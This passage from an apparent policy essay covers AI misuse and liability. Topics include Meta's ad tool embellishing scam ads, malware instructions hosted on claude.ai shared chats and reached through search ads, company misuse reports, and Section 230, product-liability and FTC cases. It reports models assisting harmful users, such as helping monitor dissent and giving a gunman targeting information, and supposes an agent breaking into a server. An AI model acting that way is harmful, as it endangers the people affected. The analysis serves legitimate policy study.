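The difference disappears when an AI tool is part of an ad business. Meta's Advantage+ Creative writes text for ads, and Meta then sells space for those ads by auction. The tool added "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" to test ads that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters ran for a week in November 2025. They pictured a man at a computer under a shower of cash and cryptocurrency, and they promised a return of 10% a week, which TechRound notes compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Dozens of people wrote to ask how they could join.

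In an account that Nation republished as *How Meta's trusted experts helped me run scam ads*, Horwitz adds that someone using the official WhatsApp account of Bluefocus, an agency he had approached, offered him $500 to help create fake American accounts. He declined. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told him the company does not allow its Chinese partners to work with foreign resellers. After Reuters showed Meta its evidence, the company deleted its partner directory and began reviewing the program and some of the partners.

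One test cannot show how often Meta's tools embellish scam ads, but neither the writing tool nor the ad review stopped an offer that no real investment could deliver.

Better wording can also raise Meta's income, whether the ad is honest or fraudulent. In the earlier Facebook example, a $10 bid was worth two cents a showing because one viewer in 500 was likely to install the app. If new wording raised the chance to one in 400, the same bid would be worth two and a half cents and win more auctions. A fraudster who uses a $20-a-month chatbot to write the ad pays the chatbot's owner the same amount whether or not anyone responds.

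Ads inside chatbots would give AI companies the incentives of an ad platform. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. If advertisers bid for a place beside an answer, the chatbot's owner loses revenue when it removes a fraudster, as Google and Meta do. A chatbot may also collect more about a user than a search engine does. Someone who types "debt help" into a search box may tell a chatbot how much they owe and to whom, which would be valuable to both lenders and swindlers.

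A commission on purchases ties income to fraud more closely than an ad auction does. If a chatbot's owner takes 2% of the sales the chatbot arranges, it earns $2,000 when a fake shop takes $100,000 for goods it never sends. But the owner can see which shop received the money, and it may have to return its commission when buyers get refunds. Google usually has neither that information nor that incentive to check what happens after a click. Free harmful software, such as a PDF editor that steals passwords, earns the chatbot's owner no commission.

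Companies can also respond to misuse by limiting a feature to paying users. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. X limited Grok's image generation there to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office objected that this turned unlawful images into a premium service. Within days, X announced restrictions on sexualized images of real people for paying users as well.

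A subscription fee doesn't rise with each harmful image, but some people may subscribe only to make them. If 5,000 people paid $8 a month for that reason, blocking the images would cost the company $40,000 a month. Charging also helps enforcement, because payment records make paying offenders easier to trace than free users.

### Malicious instructions on Claude's own site

Claude users can publish their conversations, called *shared chats*, and documents or small programs that Claude has made, called *artifacts*. Anyone with the link can open them on claude.ai, Anthropic's own domain. In 2026, attackers put false installation instructions on such pages and bought search ads that led to them. This evidence is only about harmful software.

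In February, the ad-blocking company AdGuard found Google ads aimed at people searching for Homebrew, a free tool that developers use to install programs on Macs. According to AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware*, the ads led to artifacts on Claude's site that resembled Homebrew's real instructions but contained a command that downloaded malware. The visit counters on two of these pages showed a total of about 25,000 visits. AdGuard reported one of them, and Anthropic took it down 16 hours later. The other was still up when AdGuard published its findings. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* cites more than 15,600 views for a fake guide that researchers at Moonlock Lab found on Claude's site. That guide may be one of AdGuard's two pages, so the two counts may overlap.

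The largest study, Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, recorded about 2,500 visits from Google ads to pages offering fake versions of AI tools and Mac utilities between April 8 and June 14. At first the attackers put most of these pages on GitLab, a code-hosting service. On May 6 they began using shared claude.ai chats, some of them posing as Apple Support, and from May 21 Trend Micro saw only shared chats. The instructions installed MacSync, the infostealer that the hijacked Google accounts also spread. By May 12, Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) and ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) had warned the public.

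Trend Micro calls the visitors victims, though not every visitor was necessarily infected. In a July case, the security company Huntress found a trojan that gave attackers remote control of computers at 29 organizations. It came from an artifact that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop program and appeared as an ad at the top of Bing's search results. The page had more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (2026). Huntress could see only the organizations it monitors, so that is a minimum of about one infected organization for every 240 views.

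The usual advice to check a page's address did not help, because the address was real. Anthropic labels the pages as users' unverified work, but AdGuard found the label small on a computer and missing on a phone. AdGuard argued that Anthropic should not publish users' pages on its main domain. A separate address would probably have made some visitors more careful. But on February 13 AdGuard saw the same attackers using a page on share.evernote.com, which Evernote keeps for its users' pages, so they evidently thought a separate address would work too.

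Google or Microsoft earned a fee for each click on the ads. Anthropic earned nothing from them, and many of the victims were trying to install its products. After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic, the company banned the accounts responsible, disabled the chats and began adding protections to the sharing feature. In a related case, Google told 404 Media that it had removed the ad and suspended the account (*A top Google search result for Claude plugins was planted by hackers*). The ads continued, and in October *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported more of them leading to fake pages for Claude Code.

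Google knew who was paying for the ads, and Anthropic had the instructions on the page. The links also included the Google ad campaign's number, so Anthropic could have noticed that visitors to some chats were arriving through ads. Few honest people pay to advertise a shared conversation, so Google could refuse such ads unless the AI company itself placed them. Trend Micro recommended stricter verification for these ads, but verification alone seems unlikely to be enough. Taiwan, where verification is compulsory, accounted for 772 of the visits, more than any other country.

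### What the misuse reports count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in all of 2025, so the two companies were closing accounts at a similar rate. Neither number shows how many people misused the services, since one person can open many accounts. Anthropic's total can also include accounts banned only for using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it.

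Anthropic publishes the number of successful appeals, which Google doesn't. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months and won 42,000, or about one in nine. If wrongful bans were just as common among users who did not appeal, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million users by mistake. The real number is probably lower than that, because users who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but higher than 42,000, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. That range is 0.4% to about 11% of all bans, which is too wide to judge how careful Anthropic is.

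Much of the rest of the published evidence consists of selected cases. Anthropic's September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. It separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study.

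OpenAI's reports focus more on ordinary fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests into ChatGPT and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation.

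Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. The report draws on Google's Gemini model and on investigations at hacked organizations by Google's Mandiant division. Google can therefore learn about some misuse from the victims' side, which would be hard for an AI company without a security business. A later report listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page also covers AI tools from other companies.

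To judge how well an AI company's screening works, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests its models answer and how many honest ones they refuse. Anthropic's regular statistics include neither. Anthropic does admit failures in its September report. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer but was less consistent when his requests were less obvious, and it helped a Chinese police unit monitor dissent over many sessions. Unlike Google's claim to stop over 99% of bad ads before anyone sees them, the nine-out-of-ten figure includes a request that got through. However, it covers only one person's requests, in a case that Anthropic chose to publish.

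### What an AI company can see

An AI company may see an offender's whole plan, while an ad platform sees an ad and perhaps a harmless version of the landing page. Anthropic learned that a group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket because the group returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. An ad reviewer almost never gets such direct evidence of what a customer is doing.

AI companies can still miss a customer's purpose when each request looks ordinary. Anthropic found that a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods was particularly hard to detect because the work consisted of price inquiries and tender documents. AI companies also can't see how customers use the output they copy elsewhere. A customer may send a polite letter in Indonesian to one friend or to 10,000 strangers, and if it is a scam, the victims complain to their bank, not to the company whose model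 wrote it.

Refusing a request harms an honest user less than banning their account, so a company can reasonably refuse on weaker evidence. But harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a filter as accurate as the one in the first screening example would refuse about ten honest requests for every harmful one. In biology, Anthropic deliberately accepts more of these mistakes. Its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, have safeguards that restrict many questions useful to both medicine and weapons research. A biologist with a legitimate question may get no answer, and Anthropic does not publish how often this happens.

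### Offenders who come back or go elsewhere

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that resold access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The operators returned within days, and within weeks were using new subscriptions under new names. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, which put Anthropic in much the same position as Meta with its Chinese agency accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that appeared to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

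Banned users can often turn to another model. OpenAI found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. The resale platform sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse. In the Mali case, the finished surveillance system ran on models installed on its own computers, so banning the subscriber ended the design help but did not shut the system down. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, and run it without an account that a company could close.

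Meta kept much of the revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan by showing them in other markets, but an AI company that bans a customer loses the revenue, and a competitor may gain it. AI companies therefore have reason to worry that strict rules will send customers to competitors, especially honest customers, who are more numerous and pay for longer.

A ban can be useful even if the user moves to another model, because that model may be worse. One researcher working on bird flu in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude could get help only from the company's weakest models, because stronger safeguards blocked the work on the others. Anthropic estimated that this limited the help to mostly clerical work, but it was judging its own safeguards and could not know what other models the researcher was using.

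### Why AI companies enforce at all

Some misuse costs an AI company money directly. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that hackers were stealing Claude login sessions and using up the victims' allowances (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*). When a subscriber pays a flat fee, a thief who uses the rest of the allowance adds to Anthropic's computing costs but not to its income. When stolen access is billed by use, Anthropic might earn money from the misuse until the owner notices and disputes the bill. For example, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen Claude key for about three weeks, and the charges would normally have gone to the key's owner.

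Anthropic's policing of misuse protects the company as well as the public. One of the seven areas in its September report is illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission. This directly harms Anthropic, because competitors get a low-cost copy of its work. The same accounts team therefore has a commercial reason to detect suspicious use, and some of the tools it builds to do so may also catch criminals.

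The fake pages on claude.ai gave Anthropic another reason to police misuse, because people who lost their passwords while trying to install Claude may not come back. The company has less incentive when the victims are strangers, such as the young men the dating agency deceived. They may never learn which company's model wrote the messages, and so cannot complain to it or take their business elsewhere.

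Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and disclosure could help other developers recognize similar behavior. It also shared intelligence about the resale platform with the affected AI companies. Sharing intelligence makes strict enforcement less costly to the company that does it, because a customer it bans is then less likely to find another company willing to serve them.

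## Who is liable when others misuse AI output

A scam victim who wants compensation from an AI deployer faces the same two obstacles as a victim of a scam ad. Section 230 may protect the company, and if it doesn't, the victim still needs a legal ground for holding the company responsible for what its customer did. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ordered an AI company to compensate someone harmed by a customer's use of the company's model. Most of the pending cases are about shootings and suicides, not fraud or harmful software.

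### Who wrote the text

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter persuading retirees to invest in a fund that doesn't exist, the fraudster supplies the idea but the model writes the letter.

Section 230's wording favors treating the chatbot's owner as a co-author. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that people value generative AI because it creates new text, and that a chatbot that only copied existing pages would add little to a search engine. AI companies might answer that their models remix what other people wrote. According to the article, that defense should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,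 told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor.

On the other side, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool is neutral because the user supplies the purpose, and they compare it to the Google keyword tool in *Goddard*. But that tool suggested a word or two to advertisers, while a chatbot can generate the false claims itself.

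The neutral-tool argument is more persuasive when the user supplies the deceptive content. If a fraudster pastes in a finished scam letter and asks for an Indonesian translation, the model adds nothing that makes the letter unlawful, so the company would have a fair claim to immunity. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman suggests a similar distinction in one reading of *Bouck*, the case about Meta's AI-written ads. Under that reading, Section 230 would cover material the model repeats verbatim but not new material it adds.

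Courts have decided only parts of the question. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reviews the rulings up to August. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the federal court for Northern California held that a site keeps its Section 230 immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate content, so screening with AI should not make a company liable. The same court was less protective of Meta's ad-writing tools in *Forrest* and *Bouck*. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video to a child. A court that follows *Anderson* is unlikely to grant a company immunity for text its AI writes.

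Suits over Grok's sexualized images may produce a more direct answer. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Grok's developer, xAI, in a California federal court in March 2026, and Miller (2026) sees the case as a possible test of Section 230 in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. The two sides in a proposed class action over such images spent the summer arguing about whether to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

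Liability also depends on whether a court treats the AI company as a contributor or a creator. Baran and colleagues explain that a contributor is an accomplice, so the plaintiff must show that the company knew about the wrong. A creator can be directly liable, and federal law on false advertising requires no proof of intent. On that reasoning, the maker of a genuine PDF editor could sue the company whose AI tool wrote an impostor's ad, even if nobody at the company knew the ad existed.

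AI companies have a constitutional defense as well. OpenAI argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. A Florida judge was skeptical of a similar argument in 2025, writing that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

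### A chatbot as a defective product

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof that they were careless. In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which could matter to any company that supplies a model for others to build on. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

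By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Some claim that the chatbot's design harmed its user. In a misuse case, the user got what he wanted and someone else was harmed, so the plaintiff has to allege that the product was defective because it failed to refuse or raise an alarm.

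Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed her husband and one other person. According to PBS, state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had told the gunman when and where to find the most victims and had given him information about guns and ammunition. Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT was defective because it had no proper way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer.

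OpenAI responds that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the gunman's questions had innocent explanations, since someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what happens after one. Flagging every such question would flag many frightened students. Joshi's case is therefore stronger if the conversation as a whole revealed a plan than if it only contained suspicious questions.

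The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring AI under federal product liability law. Developers would be liable for unreasonably dangerous products even when someone misused them, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A company that deploys another company's model would usually be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This would put most of the liability on the developer, which can retrain the model, but give deployers little reason to watch their customers. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

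### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses.

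If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the company's liability to the victim doesn't shrink. Suppose a hacker exploits a security flaw in a smart heating system and causes a fire that destroys €20,000 worth of a family's furniture. The manufacturer owes the family the full €20,000 and may then try to recover some of it from the hacker. This helps victims because they usually can't find the hacker.

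Misuse of a chatbot fits the directive less well. The hacker attacked the heating system, whereas a fraudster uses the chatbot as its maker intended, by asking for text. The victim would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse such requests. Lawmakers also wrote in the directive's preamble that information is not a product, so the company could argue that a scam letter is only information.

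The directive also excludes purely financial losses, which make up most of what fraudsters take. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for things used for business. A family whose photos were wiped by AI-written malware might therefore have a claim, but a retiree who sent €50,000 to a fake adviser would not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make ordinary negligence claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025.

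### Negligence and the duty to warn

In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account after its safety system flagged the user's conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. In a California federal court, OpenAI and Altman now face 41 suits over the shooting from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district.

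The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, arguing that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist to some users. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports.

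These plaintiffs allege that employees read the material and recognized the danger, which victims of scam ads usually cannot allege. But under American law, knowledge alone does not create a duty to act, so Stacey needs the comparison with a therapist. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Florida State case, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

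If reviewing an account created a duty to warn, an AI company could reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer accounts. Extending the duty to companies that ignored obvious signals would weaken that incentive, but it would also lead to more reports to the police about people who were only curious or upset.

A company can also win a negligence case by showing that it took care. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false statement by ChatGPT, a Georgia court found that OpenAI had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and had repeatedly warned users about them. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge reasoned that holding OpenAI liable just for running a system capable of mistakes would amount to strict liability. Warnings to users would be a weaker defense in a fraud case, because the user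 who reads them is the fraudster, not the victim.

A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Both estates are suing OpenAI, hers in California state court and his in federal court. Judge Seeborg, who decided *Bouck*, refused to pause the federal case while the state one proceeds, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. That procedural ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

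### Knowingly helping a fraudster

The Supreme Court's decisions in *Taamneh* and *Cox* make it hard to hold a company liable for selling the same service to everyone. But a chatbot's owner may have more evidence about a particular customer than an ad platform has. In *Bouck*, Seeborg found that Meta might have learned of the fraud before it reviewed the ads. He reasoned, as quoted on Tushnet's blog, that Meta could have known "at the moment" a scammer asked its AI tool for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and unfathomable riches.

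If other courts agreed, an openly criminal request could count as notice to the company that received it. But software received the request, and Goldman complains that the judge never seriously examined when a machine can be said to know something. A chatbot processes every word of every request, so a rule that treated processing as knowledge would make its owner responsible for nearly all misuse. A more workable rule would require that a person read the conversation or that the company ignored a safety system's warning about it.

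Plaintiffs can also allege knowledge of a product's general defects, as in *Garcia*. Judge Conway allowed the claim that Google had aided Character.AI because Google's own research had allegedly identified the dangers of the underlying model. This kind of knowledge is much easier to show than knowledge of one customer's plans, but *Taamneh* makes it doubtful that such knowledge would be enough in a fraud case.

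AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, make liability harder to assign. In the summer of 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that, under the federal hacking law, a person rather than the agent accesses a computer. Techdirt points out that it is difficult to decide which person. If a customer asks an agent to collect prices and it breaks into a competitor's server, the customer may not have intended a crime and the AI company may not have known about the task.

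### Rytr and the means of deception

The case that came closest to bringing charges against an AI deployer over what customers might do with its output was reversed. It involved Rytr, which sold more than 40 AI writing tools for $9 a month, or $29 for unlimited text. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews from a title or a few keywords.

On September 25, 2024, the FTC published a complaint against Rytr and a proposed settlement. The complaint alleged that the reviews Rytr generated contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered, so they would almost certainly be false if someone posted them. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands. The FTC charged Rytr with an unfair practice and with giving customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The second charge rests on a doctrine from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company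 that supplied shops with falsely labeled wool. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. The commissioners approved it three to two on December 16, 2024, and the agency announced the approval two days later.

The FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside on December 22, 2025. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation, but it also argues that the complaint never described a violation. It recognizes three situations in which a supplier may be liable for the means of deception:

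| Situation | Why the FTC said Rytr did not fit |
|---|---|
| The supplier provides deceptive marketing material | Rytr did not write such material itself, and customers only might have |
| The product is inherently deceptive | People can use the tool to draft honest reviews |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive | The complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of deceptive use, or that anyone published the reviews |

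Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency by the time of the reversal, had voted against the original order. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he wrote that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, and his list included online advertising space.

His comparison is weak on one point, because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, had records of what its customers generated, and its software allegedly added the false details. But his criticism of the evidence is hard to answer, because the complaint did not identify any published review.

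The reversal leaves the third situation open. If Rytr had known that a particular hotel was posting Rytr's output as guests' reviews and had kept the hotel as a customer, the FTC's current reasoning would allow a case. The order is a weak precedent for or against liability, because Rytr agreed to the order and later to setting it aside, and no court ruled on the theory.

### Laws that require disclosure

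The new state laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first among the states according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

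None of these laws is designed to compensate victims of misuse. They mainly target catastrophic risks, so an ordinary scam campaign would rarely trigger a report. They could help plaintiffs indirectly, because a court could judge a company against safeguards it published and then neglected, but that also gives companies a reason to promise little.

### The advertising model applied to a chatbot

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, for a chatbot and may be using it to write messages for a fake investment. As in the advertising example, a fraud costs victims $50,000, and an honest customer's use is worth $20,000 to other people and the customer, beyond the price. Only the revenue is different. The table shows the probability of fraud above which a company that counts only its own money would remove the customer:

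| Chance that the company must pay | Ad platform earning $10,000 | AI company earning $240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Never removes | 96% |
| 10% | Never removes | 4.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.48% |
| Best threshold for society | 37.5% | 29% |

A 10% chance of paying damages is too small to make the ad platform remove anyone, but it makes the AI company ban customers who are 95% likely to be honest. The AI company would use the best threshold for banning customers if its chance of paying were only about 1.7%, compared with 53% for the ad platform. Strong liability designed for Meta could therefore make a chatbot's owner ban far too many honest customers.

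The difficulty of tracing harm to an AI company has the opposite effect. A person who clicked an ad may remember where they saw it, and the platform has a record. The target of a scam message rarely knows whether a model wrote it, or which company's model it was. If that lowers the company's chance of paying to 0.5%, legal costs alone will not lead it to drop a subscriber it believes is 90% likely to be a fraud.

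The decision is even harder when the same output has lawful uses. Suppose 1,000 subscribers ask for similar letters to investors and 20 of them are fraudsters. Refusing all 1,000 would prevent $1 million in losses but destroy almost $20 million in value. A company certain to pay for every fraud would still refuse them all, because it would expect to pay $1,000 per subscriber and collect only $240 from each.

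Low revenue also undermines the main benefit of liability in the advertising example, which was that the platform found it worthwhile to spend $1,000 checking an advertiser with a 25% chance of being a fraud. A fully liable AI company would pay at most $180 to check a subscriber with the same chance, because it expects to earn only that much from keeping an honest one. If the check cost more, the company would ban the subscriber, although society would benefit from any check costing less than $12,500.

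These results depend heavily on the value of honest use, which nobody has measured for chatbots. If it were $2,000 beyond the price instead of $20,000, the best threshold for society would be 4.3%, and a 10% chance of paying would be about right.

### Proposals for AI companies

A general *duty of care* would require AI companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse and to compensate victims when they didn't. Courts could adapt it to new kinds of misuse without waiting for legislation. But a jury would see the one conversation that preceded a crime and not the thousands of similar ones that led to nothing, so it might judge a reasonable decision to be careless. A narrower duty could require companies to act on credible reports, follow up their own safety warnings and keep banned offenders from returning. Such a duty would be easier to apply, since a court could check the company's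 records, and would cost less than investigating every doubtful subscriber.

*Identity checks* could apply only to risky functions, such as advanced help with hacking or biology. They would help the police trace offenders, which matters more for chatbots than for ads because misuse of a chatbot's output is so hard to attribute. Criminals can still buy stolen identities or resold access, or run an open-weight model without an account. When they do, the check mostly burdens honest researchers. Identity checks therefore make sense only while the restricted function is much better than anything available without them, and a government would have to reconsider them as open-weight models improve.

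Under an *audit-based safe harbor*, a company whose safeguards passed an independent audit would be protected from some claims. It could then look for misuse without fearing that its findings would become evidence against it, and a small deployer would know in advance what the law required. The danger is that auditors test for known kinds of misuse and are often paid by the company they audit. Full protection would also remove any legal incentive to do more than pass the audit. The fake pages on claude.ai exploited a sharing feature rather than the model's answers, so an audit of the model's refusals would have missed them. A safer version would treat the audit as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could rebut, and would end the protection once the company knew of a particular abuse.

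*Compulsory insurance* addresses a different problem, that some small deployers could never pay for the harm their customers cause. Insurers might also charge less for better safeguards, but they set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, and few victims can prove which model a fraudster used. If an insurer has a 0.5% chance of paying for a fraudulent account that costs its victims $50,000, its expected cost is only $250. Insurance would therefore do little to make deployers careful unless the law first made it easier to trace misuse to a particular model.
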